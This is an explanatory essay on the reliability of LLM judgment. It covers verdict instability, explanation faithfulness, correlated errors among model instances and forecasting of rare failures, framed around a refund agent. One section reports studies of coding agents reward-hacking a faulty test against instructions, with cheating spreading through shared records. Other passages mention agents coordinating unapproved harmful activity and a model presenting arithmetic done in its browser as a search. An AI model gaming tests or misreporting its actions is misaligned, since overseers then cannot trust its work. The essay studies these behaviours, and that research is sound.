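| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |

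Trivial edits to the weather or the time of day changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same case did, so the models' verdicts do not appear to depend on these details. The instability came from repetition itself and varied by model. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96 percent of cases, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 87 percent.

The label "point-of-view shifts" describes only part of the narration result. Rewriting a post in the third person changed 27 percent of verdicts. But the posts were already in the first person, and rewriting them in the first person without the forum's slang and with "Am I at fault?" at the end still changed 21 percent. Most of the effect therefore came with the change in wording, and the change of narrator added only about six percentage points.

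Some of the remarks meant to win sympathy are arguably relevant. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. A human reader might also think worse of someone so sure of himself. But the new sentence doesn't describe anything he did to her, so whether the models were inconsistent or were responding to a relevant change depends on whether blame covers attitude as well as conduct.

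Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message is a better test, because their location shouldn't matter under any theory of blame. The move still changed over a fifth of the verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed the fewest, at 11 percent, and GPT-4.1 the most, at 39 percent, although GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent when the prompt stayed the same. An operator who tested only by repeating the same prompt would therefore have picked the model most affected by where the instructions appear.

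Even with longer reasoning, four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts in a smaller version of the experiment. Verdicts were less stable when the models rechecked their conclusions, though the difficulty of the cases could again explain both the rechecking and the instability.

### The same considerations, weighed differently

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. The study tested whether eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, still notice what matters when a case is full of noise. The models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, both as written and with Shaw's stories, irrelevant details, or an unrelated chat history added.

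To compare two lists, the team turned each feature into a vector of numbers, much as Hägele and colleagues did with free answers. They measured the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The team matched each feature with its closest counterpart on the other list and averaged the results. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models, compared with a baseline of 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

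So the noisy lists clearly concerned the same cases as the clean ones, but it is harder to say how close they were. Nemotron 3 Super scored about 0.80 against a floor of 0.63, a little under half of the way from unrelated to identical. Comparing two lists for the same clean case would show how much of the remaining gap is ordinary variation between runs. The number of features also changed with the noise for most models. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change of format but acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect a moral shift. They also warn that a model that produced the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable.

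This result contradicts Shaw's less than it seems to. Kilov's team tested much larger models and let them reason at length. They also asked only for a list of considerations, not a decision, and a model can list the same considerations but change its decision.

Take the coat again. Suppose an agent always notes both the employee's promise and the published terms, and gives them weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. With only two options, the softmax formula for turning scores into probabilities becomes

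P(refund) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁ − *w*₂)))

If the weights are 2.0 and 1.8, the chance of a refund is 55 percent. If an irritable tone in the customer's message then reduces the weight on the promise by 0.4, the chance drops to 45 percent and the more likely decision changes, though the agent would list the same two considerations. In a clear case, with weights of 4 and 1, the same reduction lowers the chance only from 95 to 93 percent.

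Real models don't store two separate weights, but the sketch fits the experimental results. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits flipped verdicts most often in cases where a model's verdict already varied from run to run. Human judges can disagree in the same way, when a majority and a dissent cite the same facts but weigh them differently. But a judge can be asked to defend that weighting, and tone of voice would not be a good reason for it.

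Tests of judgment therefore have to connect the considerations to the decision. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, Nature, 2026) centres on this requirement. It distinguishes moral performance, producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Competence is hard to establish because a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any, real decisions involve many considerations at once, and people in different societies hold different moral views.

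The road-map proposes combining adversarial tests, which look for cases where apparent competence fails, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. For the refund agent, an adversarial test might be a claim that resembles a typical case of unfair treatment but lacks the fact that makes such cases unfair. A confirmatory test might check whether the refund grows with the harm the shop caused. The road-map sets out a research programme and does not evaluate current models.

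### Whether the stated reason did the work

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines this practically, by adding a single factor to the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions that factor if and only if it changes the decision. For example, if a model's opinion of a man who stayed late to finish a colleague's report changes when the prompt says he did it "secretly", the new explanation should mention the secrecy.

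Models often fail checks of this kind. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Similarly, a refund agent could refuse a refund because of a manager's note about costs but cite only the terms of sale in its explanation.

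An omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation worthless, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested what it is worth in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for decisions with explanations, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, with up to two details changed. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. This is close to asking whether the decider would apply its reason again. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

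gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations of the same decisions by other, sometimes stronger, models. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information that other models lack.

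Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to let a car continue straight and kill four men or swerve it into four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The stated principle therefore doesn't explain these decisions.

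Randomness may explain some of the other failures. The team took one answer from each model per case, so a model that did apply its reason but occasionally varied between runs would look unfaithful.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used a more direct test. Small open models chose among several candidates to answer a factual question, and their output listed a fact as missing from a rejected candidate's profile, such as a date of death. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. If the missing fact was the real reason for the rejection, adding it should have more effect than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

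The effect appeared in one group of three models, with odds about 3.6 times as high. It wasn't statistically significant with three other models, or when the first three had six candidates to choose from instead of four. The most secure finding was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate the model had named than to one it hadn't mentioned. The rival a model names may therefore be a better guide to which candidate came close than the model's stated reason is to why that candidate lost. In about 32 percent of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing.

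How faithful an explanation needs to be depends partly on what it is for. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues this using the notices lenders send to people they refuse credit. It holds that the choice of measure must suit the disclosure rules and the purposes of disclosure, as well as what is being explained. A refused customer mainly needs to know which fact would have changed the result, while someone checking whether the agent exercised judgment also needs to know that the same fact will count next time.

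### Judgment as a design aim

Some developers deliberately train their models to exercise judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. It generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", but keeps some firm prohibitions.

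The document gives two reasons for favoring judgment over rules. Anthropic considers Claude capable enough to be trusted like an experienced professional, and it thinks unexplained rules generalize badly. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might come to behave as though protecting itself mattered more than helping. The document also acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, and are harder to talk a model out of. It recommends them where errors would be severe or judgment may not be robust enough.

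All this is evidence of Anthropic's aims. Askell and colleagues say that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals. The experiments don't show whether Anthropic has succeeded either, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in 2025, before Anthropic published the document, and Claude Opus 4.6 listed considerations for Kilov's team without deciding anything. A developer could test this directly by training one copy of a model on such a document and another on a list of rules, then giving both the same refund claims several times, with the fault changed, with the wording changed, and with nothing changed.

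## Whether many instances vary independently or together

Suppose a shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund, and the shop runs a second instance on the same complaint as a check. If the two vary independently, the first mistake makes a second no more likely. But instances of one model share their weights and often part of their context, and either could make them vary together. Whatever led the first instance to refuse would then also affect the second, making it less likely to catch the mistake.

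### Independent draws, correlated decisions

Instances decide any single complaint independently, because the software makes a fresh random draw for each instance. But their decisions are correlated across many complaints, because the agent is more likely to grant some complaints than others.

Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the agent grants a refund for complaint *i*, and let *p* be the average of *p*ᵢ over all complaints. Suppose two instances receive the same randomly chosen complaint. Let *X* be 1 if the first instance grants a refund and 0 if it refuses, and define *Y* the same way for the second instance. *X* and *Y* each have mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*).

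For a given complaint the draws are independent, so both instances grant the refund with probability *p*ᵢ². Over all complaints, the average of *XY* is therefore the average of *p*ᵢ². The covariance is the average of *XY* minus the product of the two averages:

covariance = average of *p*ᵢ² − *p*² = Var(*p*ᵢ)

Dividing by the variance of a decision gives the correlation:

ρ = Var(*p*ᵢ) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

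Suppose the agent grants a refund with probability 0.9 for half of the complaints and 0.1 for the other half. The average is 0.5, and every *p*ᵢ lies 0.4 away from it, so Var(*p*ᵢ) is 0.16. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, the correlation is 0.64. If the first instance grants a refund, the complaint probably belongs to the 0.9 group, so the chance that the second instance also grants it rises from 50 to 82 percent.

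The more consistently an agent decides the same case, the more correlated its instances' decisions are. The correlation would be 0 if the agent had a 50 percent chance of granting each complaint, and 1 if it always granted the same half of the complaints and refused the rest.

Statisticians call this arrangement a Bernoulli mixture. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* notes that the correlation in such a mixture can't be negative, because a variance can't be. So under sampling alone, a mistake by one instance never makes a mistake by another less likely.

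The formula applies to instances that handle the same complaint, or complaints so similar that the agent gives them about the same chance. Instances that handle unrelated complaints may be uncorrelated.

### How many deciders a group is worth

The average of *N* independent decisions, each with variance *v*, has a variance of *v*/*N*. If every pair of decisions has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger, at *v*(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. The effective number of instances is the number of independent deciders whose average would vary just as much:

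*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.64, ten instances are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.64) = 10 / 6.76, or about 1.5 independent deciders. A hundred are equivalent to 1.55. The total can't exceed 1/ρ, about 1.56, however many instances the shop adds. This limits what the shop can gain from a majority vote, which reduces noise but keeps the agent's leaning.

### Correlations in real models

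The same formula works for mistakes, with *p*ᵢ as the chance of an error on question *i*. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation for four small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM families. The models chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions about common misconceptions. The researchers listed each run's errors over 50 questions as zeros and ones and correlated the lists.

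Errors from two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The correlation between runs of two different models was 0.40. Ten instances of one model are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and ten instances with a correlation of 0.40 would be equivalent to about 2.2.

The team also had copies of Llama bet on the answers in a simulated prediction market, where the price of each answer reflects how much the traders have bet on it. Ten honest traders got 67.6 percent of the questions right, no better than the 70.2 percent that one copy got alone, and forty did no better. The traders could see the current price, so they may have influenced each other, but Llama's errors were nearly as correlated in separate runs without a market.

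Raising the temperature made Llama's errors less correlated:

| Temperature | Error correlation | Value of ten instances | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 71.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 69.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 69.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 3.4 | 61.9% |

On a two-choice question, a higher temperature pulls the chance of an error towards one half, so the chances differ less from question to question and Var(*p*ᵢ) falls. At a temperature of 1.5, the instances are much more independent, but only because they have started to get easier questions wrong at random. Giving the ten traders different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, worked better, reducing the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy.

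Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the better-liked of two answers. They compared published versions of the same model from before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the Tulu 3 model with 8 billion weights, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion. It rose more in a third comparison, from 0.18 to 0.64, but that model had scored barely above chance before this stage, which may have kept its initial correlation low.

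Their explanation is that the training concentrates probability on the preferred answer, so separate samples produce it more often. This needn't make a model worse, since the larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 68 to 78 percent at the same stage. Preference training seems to make a model's answers more consistent, whether they are right or wrong.

These figures don't transfer directly to the shop's agent. The study tested no model with more than 70 billion weights, and questions about misconceptions may produce more shared errors than ordinary work does. Also, with only two options, any two wrong runs must give the same wrong answer.

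### Larger models and longer tasks

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

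Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. New wording, a different order of options and a higher temperature hardly changed the result. Estimates for larger panels are similar, at about 2.6 votes for 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026) and about two for 32 judges in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026).

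People's judgments are correlated too, but Kohli estimates that small panels of people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. The comparison favors people, because the correct answer to each item was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so people as a group could never be wrong on this test.

Instances can share a misreading on longer tasks. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents write programs from a specification for a missile-defence exercise. They ran the 48 programs that passed a first check on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common fault, found in many programs, was using the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.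 A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

Human programmers working from this specification had also produced correlated failures in a well-known 1986 experiment. Redundancy still helped despite the correlation. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs.

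Voting among programs helps less when they all come from the same model than when they come from different models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared the benefit of a three-program vote with the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. Programs from different models achieved 44 percent of the expected benefit, and programs from the same model achieved 27 percent. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed.

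Reasoning before answering can also make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, so that each model's weights stayed the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent. But the models also made far fewer errors, and on balance voting helped about as much as it did with reasoning off.

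This may be compatible, despite the apparent conflict, with the finding by Hägele and colleagues that answers scattered more when models reasoned for longer. They compared long reasoning with short, while Althoubi compared reasoning with none and counted only how often wrong answers matched. A model's wrong answers could cluster around a few mistakes once it starts to reason, and still vary more among those mistakes as the reasoning gets longer.

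### The choice of baseline

Researchers can interpret a correlation between models only against a baseline for how independent models would behave. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing this baseline, and that their choice can determine the result.

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. A simple baseline predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of questions. But if half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has a 60 percent chance on the other half, they will match on 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6² + 0.4²) = 76 percent, even if neither model's result on a question affects the other's. The extra 8 points come entirely from differences in difficulty between the questions.

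Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two public leaderboards that Kim's team had used and added question difficulty to the baseline. On one, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On the other, which covers a wider range of open models, some excess correlation remained and seemed to depend on the models' developer or family.

Adding question difficulty to the baseline creates another problem, because researchers usually estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost uncorrelated, because the baseline treated any blind spot they shared as question difficulty. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

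The objection applies most clearly to instances of one model. In the example with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the correlation of 0.64 falls to zero once the baseline accounts for each complaint's own chance. Which figure is right depends on its use. The shop doesn't know which complaints its agent tends to misjudge, so a second run adds little and 0.64 is the relevant number. Someone who wants to know whether two companies' models have learned the same bias should allow for difficulty first, because two unrelated students would also both fail the hardest questions in an exam.

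The correlation of 0.40 that Begin's team found between different models is therefore weak evidence of a shared flaw. Question difficulty is less likely to explain the gap between 0.40 and 0.68, because the questions were equally hard in both comparisons. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, and found that it explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall against independent voting. This measure avoids the circularity, although a question can be easy for people and hard for models.

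A high correlation is also not a problem when the shared decision is right. Suppose an agent always refunds customers whom the shop charged twice and never refunds customers who made up a fault. Its decisions on these complaints have a correlation of 1, so ten instances provide no more information than one, but every decision is correct. Customers with identical complaints also get identical answers, as equal treatment requires.

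The shop can no longer treat agreement as confirmation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes this point about a panel of ten model judges whose unanimous votes, even when right, carry no more evidence than those of about 3.5 independent judges. In Kohli's experiment, the nine models were wrong on 9 percent of the items on which they all agreed, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent.

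### Agents that read each other's work

Instances can also vary together because they read the same text. If a manager added a note about the cost of refunds to every customer's file, the chance of a refund could fall for every customer on the same day. Agents that work in teams write some of this shared text themselves.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how reward hacking spreads between coding agents through a record of their work. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions before each experiment. About 80 percent of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the rest ran on five other commercial models.

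Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions always forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that recognized particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

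Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions: that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

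Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat listed in the file as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The cheaters wrote their own code rather than pasting in their teammate's.

The table shows how single changes to the shared text affected GPT-5.6 Luna. The starting rates differ because the rows come from different experiments.

| Change | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
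|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat added to the record | 44% | 96% |
| Labels removed from the record | 96% | 88% |
| Sentence about acceptance removed | 96% | 81% |
| Line added that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| One warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer took over the labelling, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well only if the system hadn't already accepted the cheat. When it had, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat was unlabelled and the warning was the same.

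Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. The share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds when the honest agents kept silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest 2 percent. Differences between the problems may explain some of this gap, since a problem that is easy to cheat on would lead to more cheating throughout a network. All 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

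Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and the result may not hold for others. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to cheat and found that the cheating could spread to stronger commercial models through code and shared memory. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in that study far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

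Shared weights and shared context can reinforce each other, because instances with the same leaning write the text that other instances read. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest that biases common to many models could compound in this way, though they didn't test this. They point to the 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

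### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations for the jump in cheating. An accepted cheat may have changed what agents took to be permitted, in which case the shared record led many instances to a new reading of their instructions. Or it may only have shown them how to pass a test that they had been unable to pass, in which case they may have read the objective as "get the tests to pass" from the beginning.

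The best evidence for the permission explanation comes from agents who saw no cheat. When Vaid gave agents working alone the sentence about acceptance, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did. The two groups differed in other ways too, but neither had seen a method for cheating, and many agents in the first group found one anyway, so inability can't be the main reason that agents rarely cheated without the sentence. The audit result also supports the permission explanation, because the code in the record stayed the same and only its approval changed.

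Agents also cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but this is weaker evidence because stated reasons may not have produced the decision. In addition, Vaid looked for a signal of permission inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 1 matched an explicit statement that cheating was allowed, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35, but the margins of error overlap.

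Sixty-eight percent of agents still cheated after reading that an audit had reversed the teammate's acceptance and penalized the teammate. Permission doesn't explain this, but learning a method would, because rejected code still shows how to pass the test. In another experiment, an anonymous snippet of working code for the cheat raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate made no further difference.

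Adding a note to the record that the test was faulty cut cheating by GPT-4.1 from 86 to 44 percent, although the agents could still see both the method and its acceptance. Some agents may have taken the wrong expected answer as part of the task, and stopped cheating once they learned it was a mistake. They would then have changed their reading of the task rather than of what the rules allowed.

Permission to cheat and a method for doing so probably both contributed, and most of the experiments gave agents both at once. To separate the two, a researcher could tell agents that the team had accepted a cheat but not show them the code. Agents that had lacked only a method would then cheat no more than before.

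## What variation does to the outcome of a million actions

Noise is at best a partial safeguard against a misreading at scale. Unlike Robodebt's averaging rule, an agent that follows a harmful reading only occasionally doesn't impose it on everyone, but it will still make many mistakes if it acts often enough.

Suppose the shop's agent makes a million refund decisions, each for a customer owed 80 dollars. In each decision it has a 3 percent chance of following a harmful reading of "unfairly" under which the customer gets nothing.

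### One average, three spreads

If the draws are independent, the agent wrongly refuses 1,000,000 × 0.03 = 30,000 customers on average. The standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 171, so in 95 percent of batches the total is within about 340 of 30,000. This is almost as predictable as a program with a fixed rule of refusing every complaint about a late parcel, which would refuse exactly 30,000 customers if that many complained.

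The noise does change which customers are harmed. The fixed rule harms every customer with a late parcel, while the noisy agent's mistakes are scattered across all million decisions. Those mistakes are harder to undo because they share no feature the shop could search for, so it would have to recheck every decision.

At the other extreme, one shared instruction might determine how the agent reads the objective for every customer. If there is a 3 percent chance that a manager words it badly, the agent will wrongly refuse all million customers with that probability and otherwise none. Between these extremes, decisions about different customers are partly correlated.

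A million decisions with a correlation of only 0.1 are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of instances. The standard deviation of the total is then 1,000,000 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 10), or about 54,000. Since the mean is 30,000 and the total can't fall below zero, the distribution has to be lopsided. For example, a misleading note might reach the agent in 24 percent of batches and cause about 127,000 wrong refusals each time, with none in the other batches.

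The higher correlations measured between copies of one model don't apply here, because those copies were answering the same question. The spread of the total widens only if there is a common cause, such as a note in every file. Differences in how easy the complaints are to misread don't widen it.

The table uses the misleading note for the middle case.

| How the decisions are related | Average total | Standard deviation | Chance of over 100,000 mistakes | Chance of at least one |
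|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30,000 | 171 | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 30,000 | 54,000 | 24% | 24% |
| One shared instruction | 30,000 | 171,000 | 3% | 3% |

If each mistake costs the same regardless of how many others occur, and the shop can repair it later, only the average number of mistakes matters. At 80 dollars per mistake, the expected bill is 2.4 million dollars in all three cases.

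The spread matters when harm becomes irreversible past some point. If the shop has 8 million dollars in reserve, more than 100,000 mistakes will bankrupt it. Independent errors almost never bankrupt the shop. The misleading note bankrupts it in 24 percent of batches. The shared instruction does so in only 3 percent, but in those batches it leaves ten times as many customers unpaid as the reserve could cover.

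Independent draws protect against a catastrophe that takes many mistakes, but they make irreversible damage from a single mistake more likely. Suppose the harmful reading leads the agent to erase the shop's only copy of its order records. With independent draws, the agent is practically certain to erase them at some point, while with one shared instruction there is a 97 percent chance that it never does.

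### Readings too rare to show up in tests

A reading that the agent follows once in a million decisions would almost never appear in a test of a thousand. Over a million independent decisions, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

A reading that occurs on average once per million decisions will appear two or more times in some batches of a million and not at all in 37 percent of them. Over ten million decisions, the chance that it appears at least once rises to 99.995 percent. Testing gives weak reassurance even about more common readings, because a thousand decisions without a mistake are still compatible with a rate of about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 mistakes in a million.

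*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast such failures from small tests. The method estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on a given run. A query that fails once in 10,000 runs and one that fails once in ten billion both look safe after a single try, but the first is far riskier at scale.

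The team found that the riskiest queries follow a regular pattern. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, then approximately

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ

They fit *C* and *k* to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the curve. If the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.01 percent chance of failure and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance, the left-hand side falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the forecast chance of failure is about 0.6 percent for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 2 percent for the riskiest in 100,000.

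Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, mainly with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the failure probability of the riskiest query among 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also found that a deployment could be likely to produce at least one failure even when no single query was likely to cause one.

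In a test closer to the shop's situation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received different system prompts, such as one making it a health assistant, and answered questions about whether it would take actions like seeking power. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. But the questions were multiple-choice, and the method assumes that queries in actual use resemble those in the test.

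For most of the misuse forecasts, the team measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling whole answers took too much computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate the probability of harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives an answer a thousand times as often, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an answer.

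Their direct counts show how much a single run can miss. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. Rewording also changed the odds. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful of 25 rewrites raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from below one in a million to 19 percent. A shop that measured its agent's error rate on one phrasing of a complaint could therefore misjudge the rate on another by several orders of magnitude.

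Another follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), applies the forecasting method of Jones's team to the worst cases of agents. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. The team breaks a rare event into steps and multiplies their probabilities, so three steps with a 10 percent chance each give one in a thousand. The prompts were artificial, and the team warns against reading the results as rates in actual use.

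In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues removed the last answer from past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write a replacement, and counted the misbehaviour to forecast how often it would occur after release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

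Some forecasts were much worse. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, or 352 cases in a million answers instead of the predicted 17. Overall, the forecasts for this model were no better than assuming that its predecessor's rates would continue, though they did better where rates had changed substantially.

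### When a checker chooses among the attempts

So far the shop has acted on the agent's first decision. Suppose it adds a checker that accepts only decisions that cost nothing, and reruns the agent up to ten times until the checker accepts one. A correct decision pays 80 dollars, so only the harmful reading can pass. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them follows it is

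1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

The shop now wrongly refuses about 263,000 customers instead of 30,000, with the same agent and the same weights.

Rerunning the agent can increase the number of harmful decisions only if its misreadings vary between runs and the checker accepts harmful decisions more often than correct ones. If the agent misread the same 3 percent of complaints on every run and no others, the total would stay at 30,000. If the checker accepted both kinds of decision equally often, 3 percent of the accepted decisions would be harmful. If it accepted every harmful decision but only a tenth of the correct ones, the share would be 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.097), or about 24 percent.

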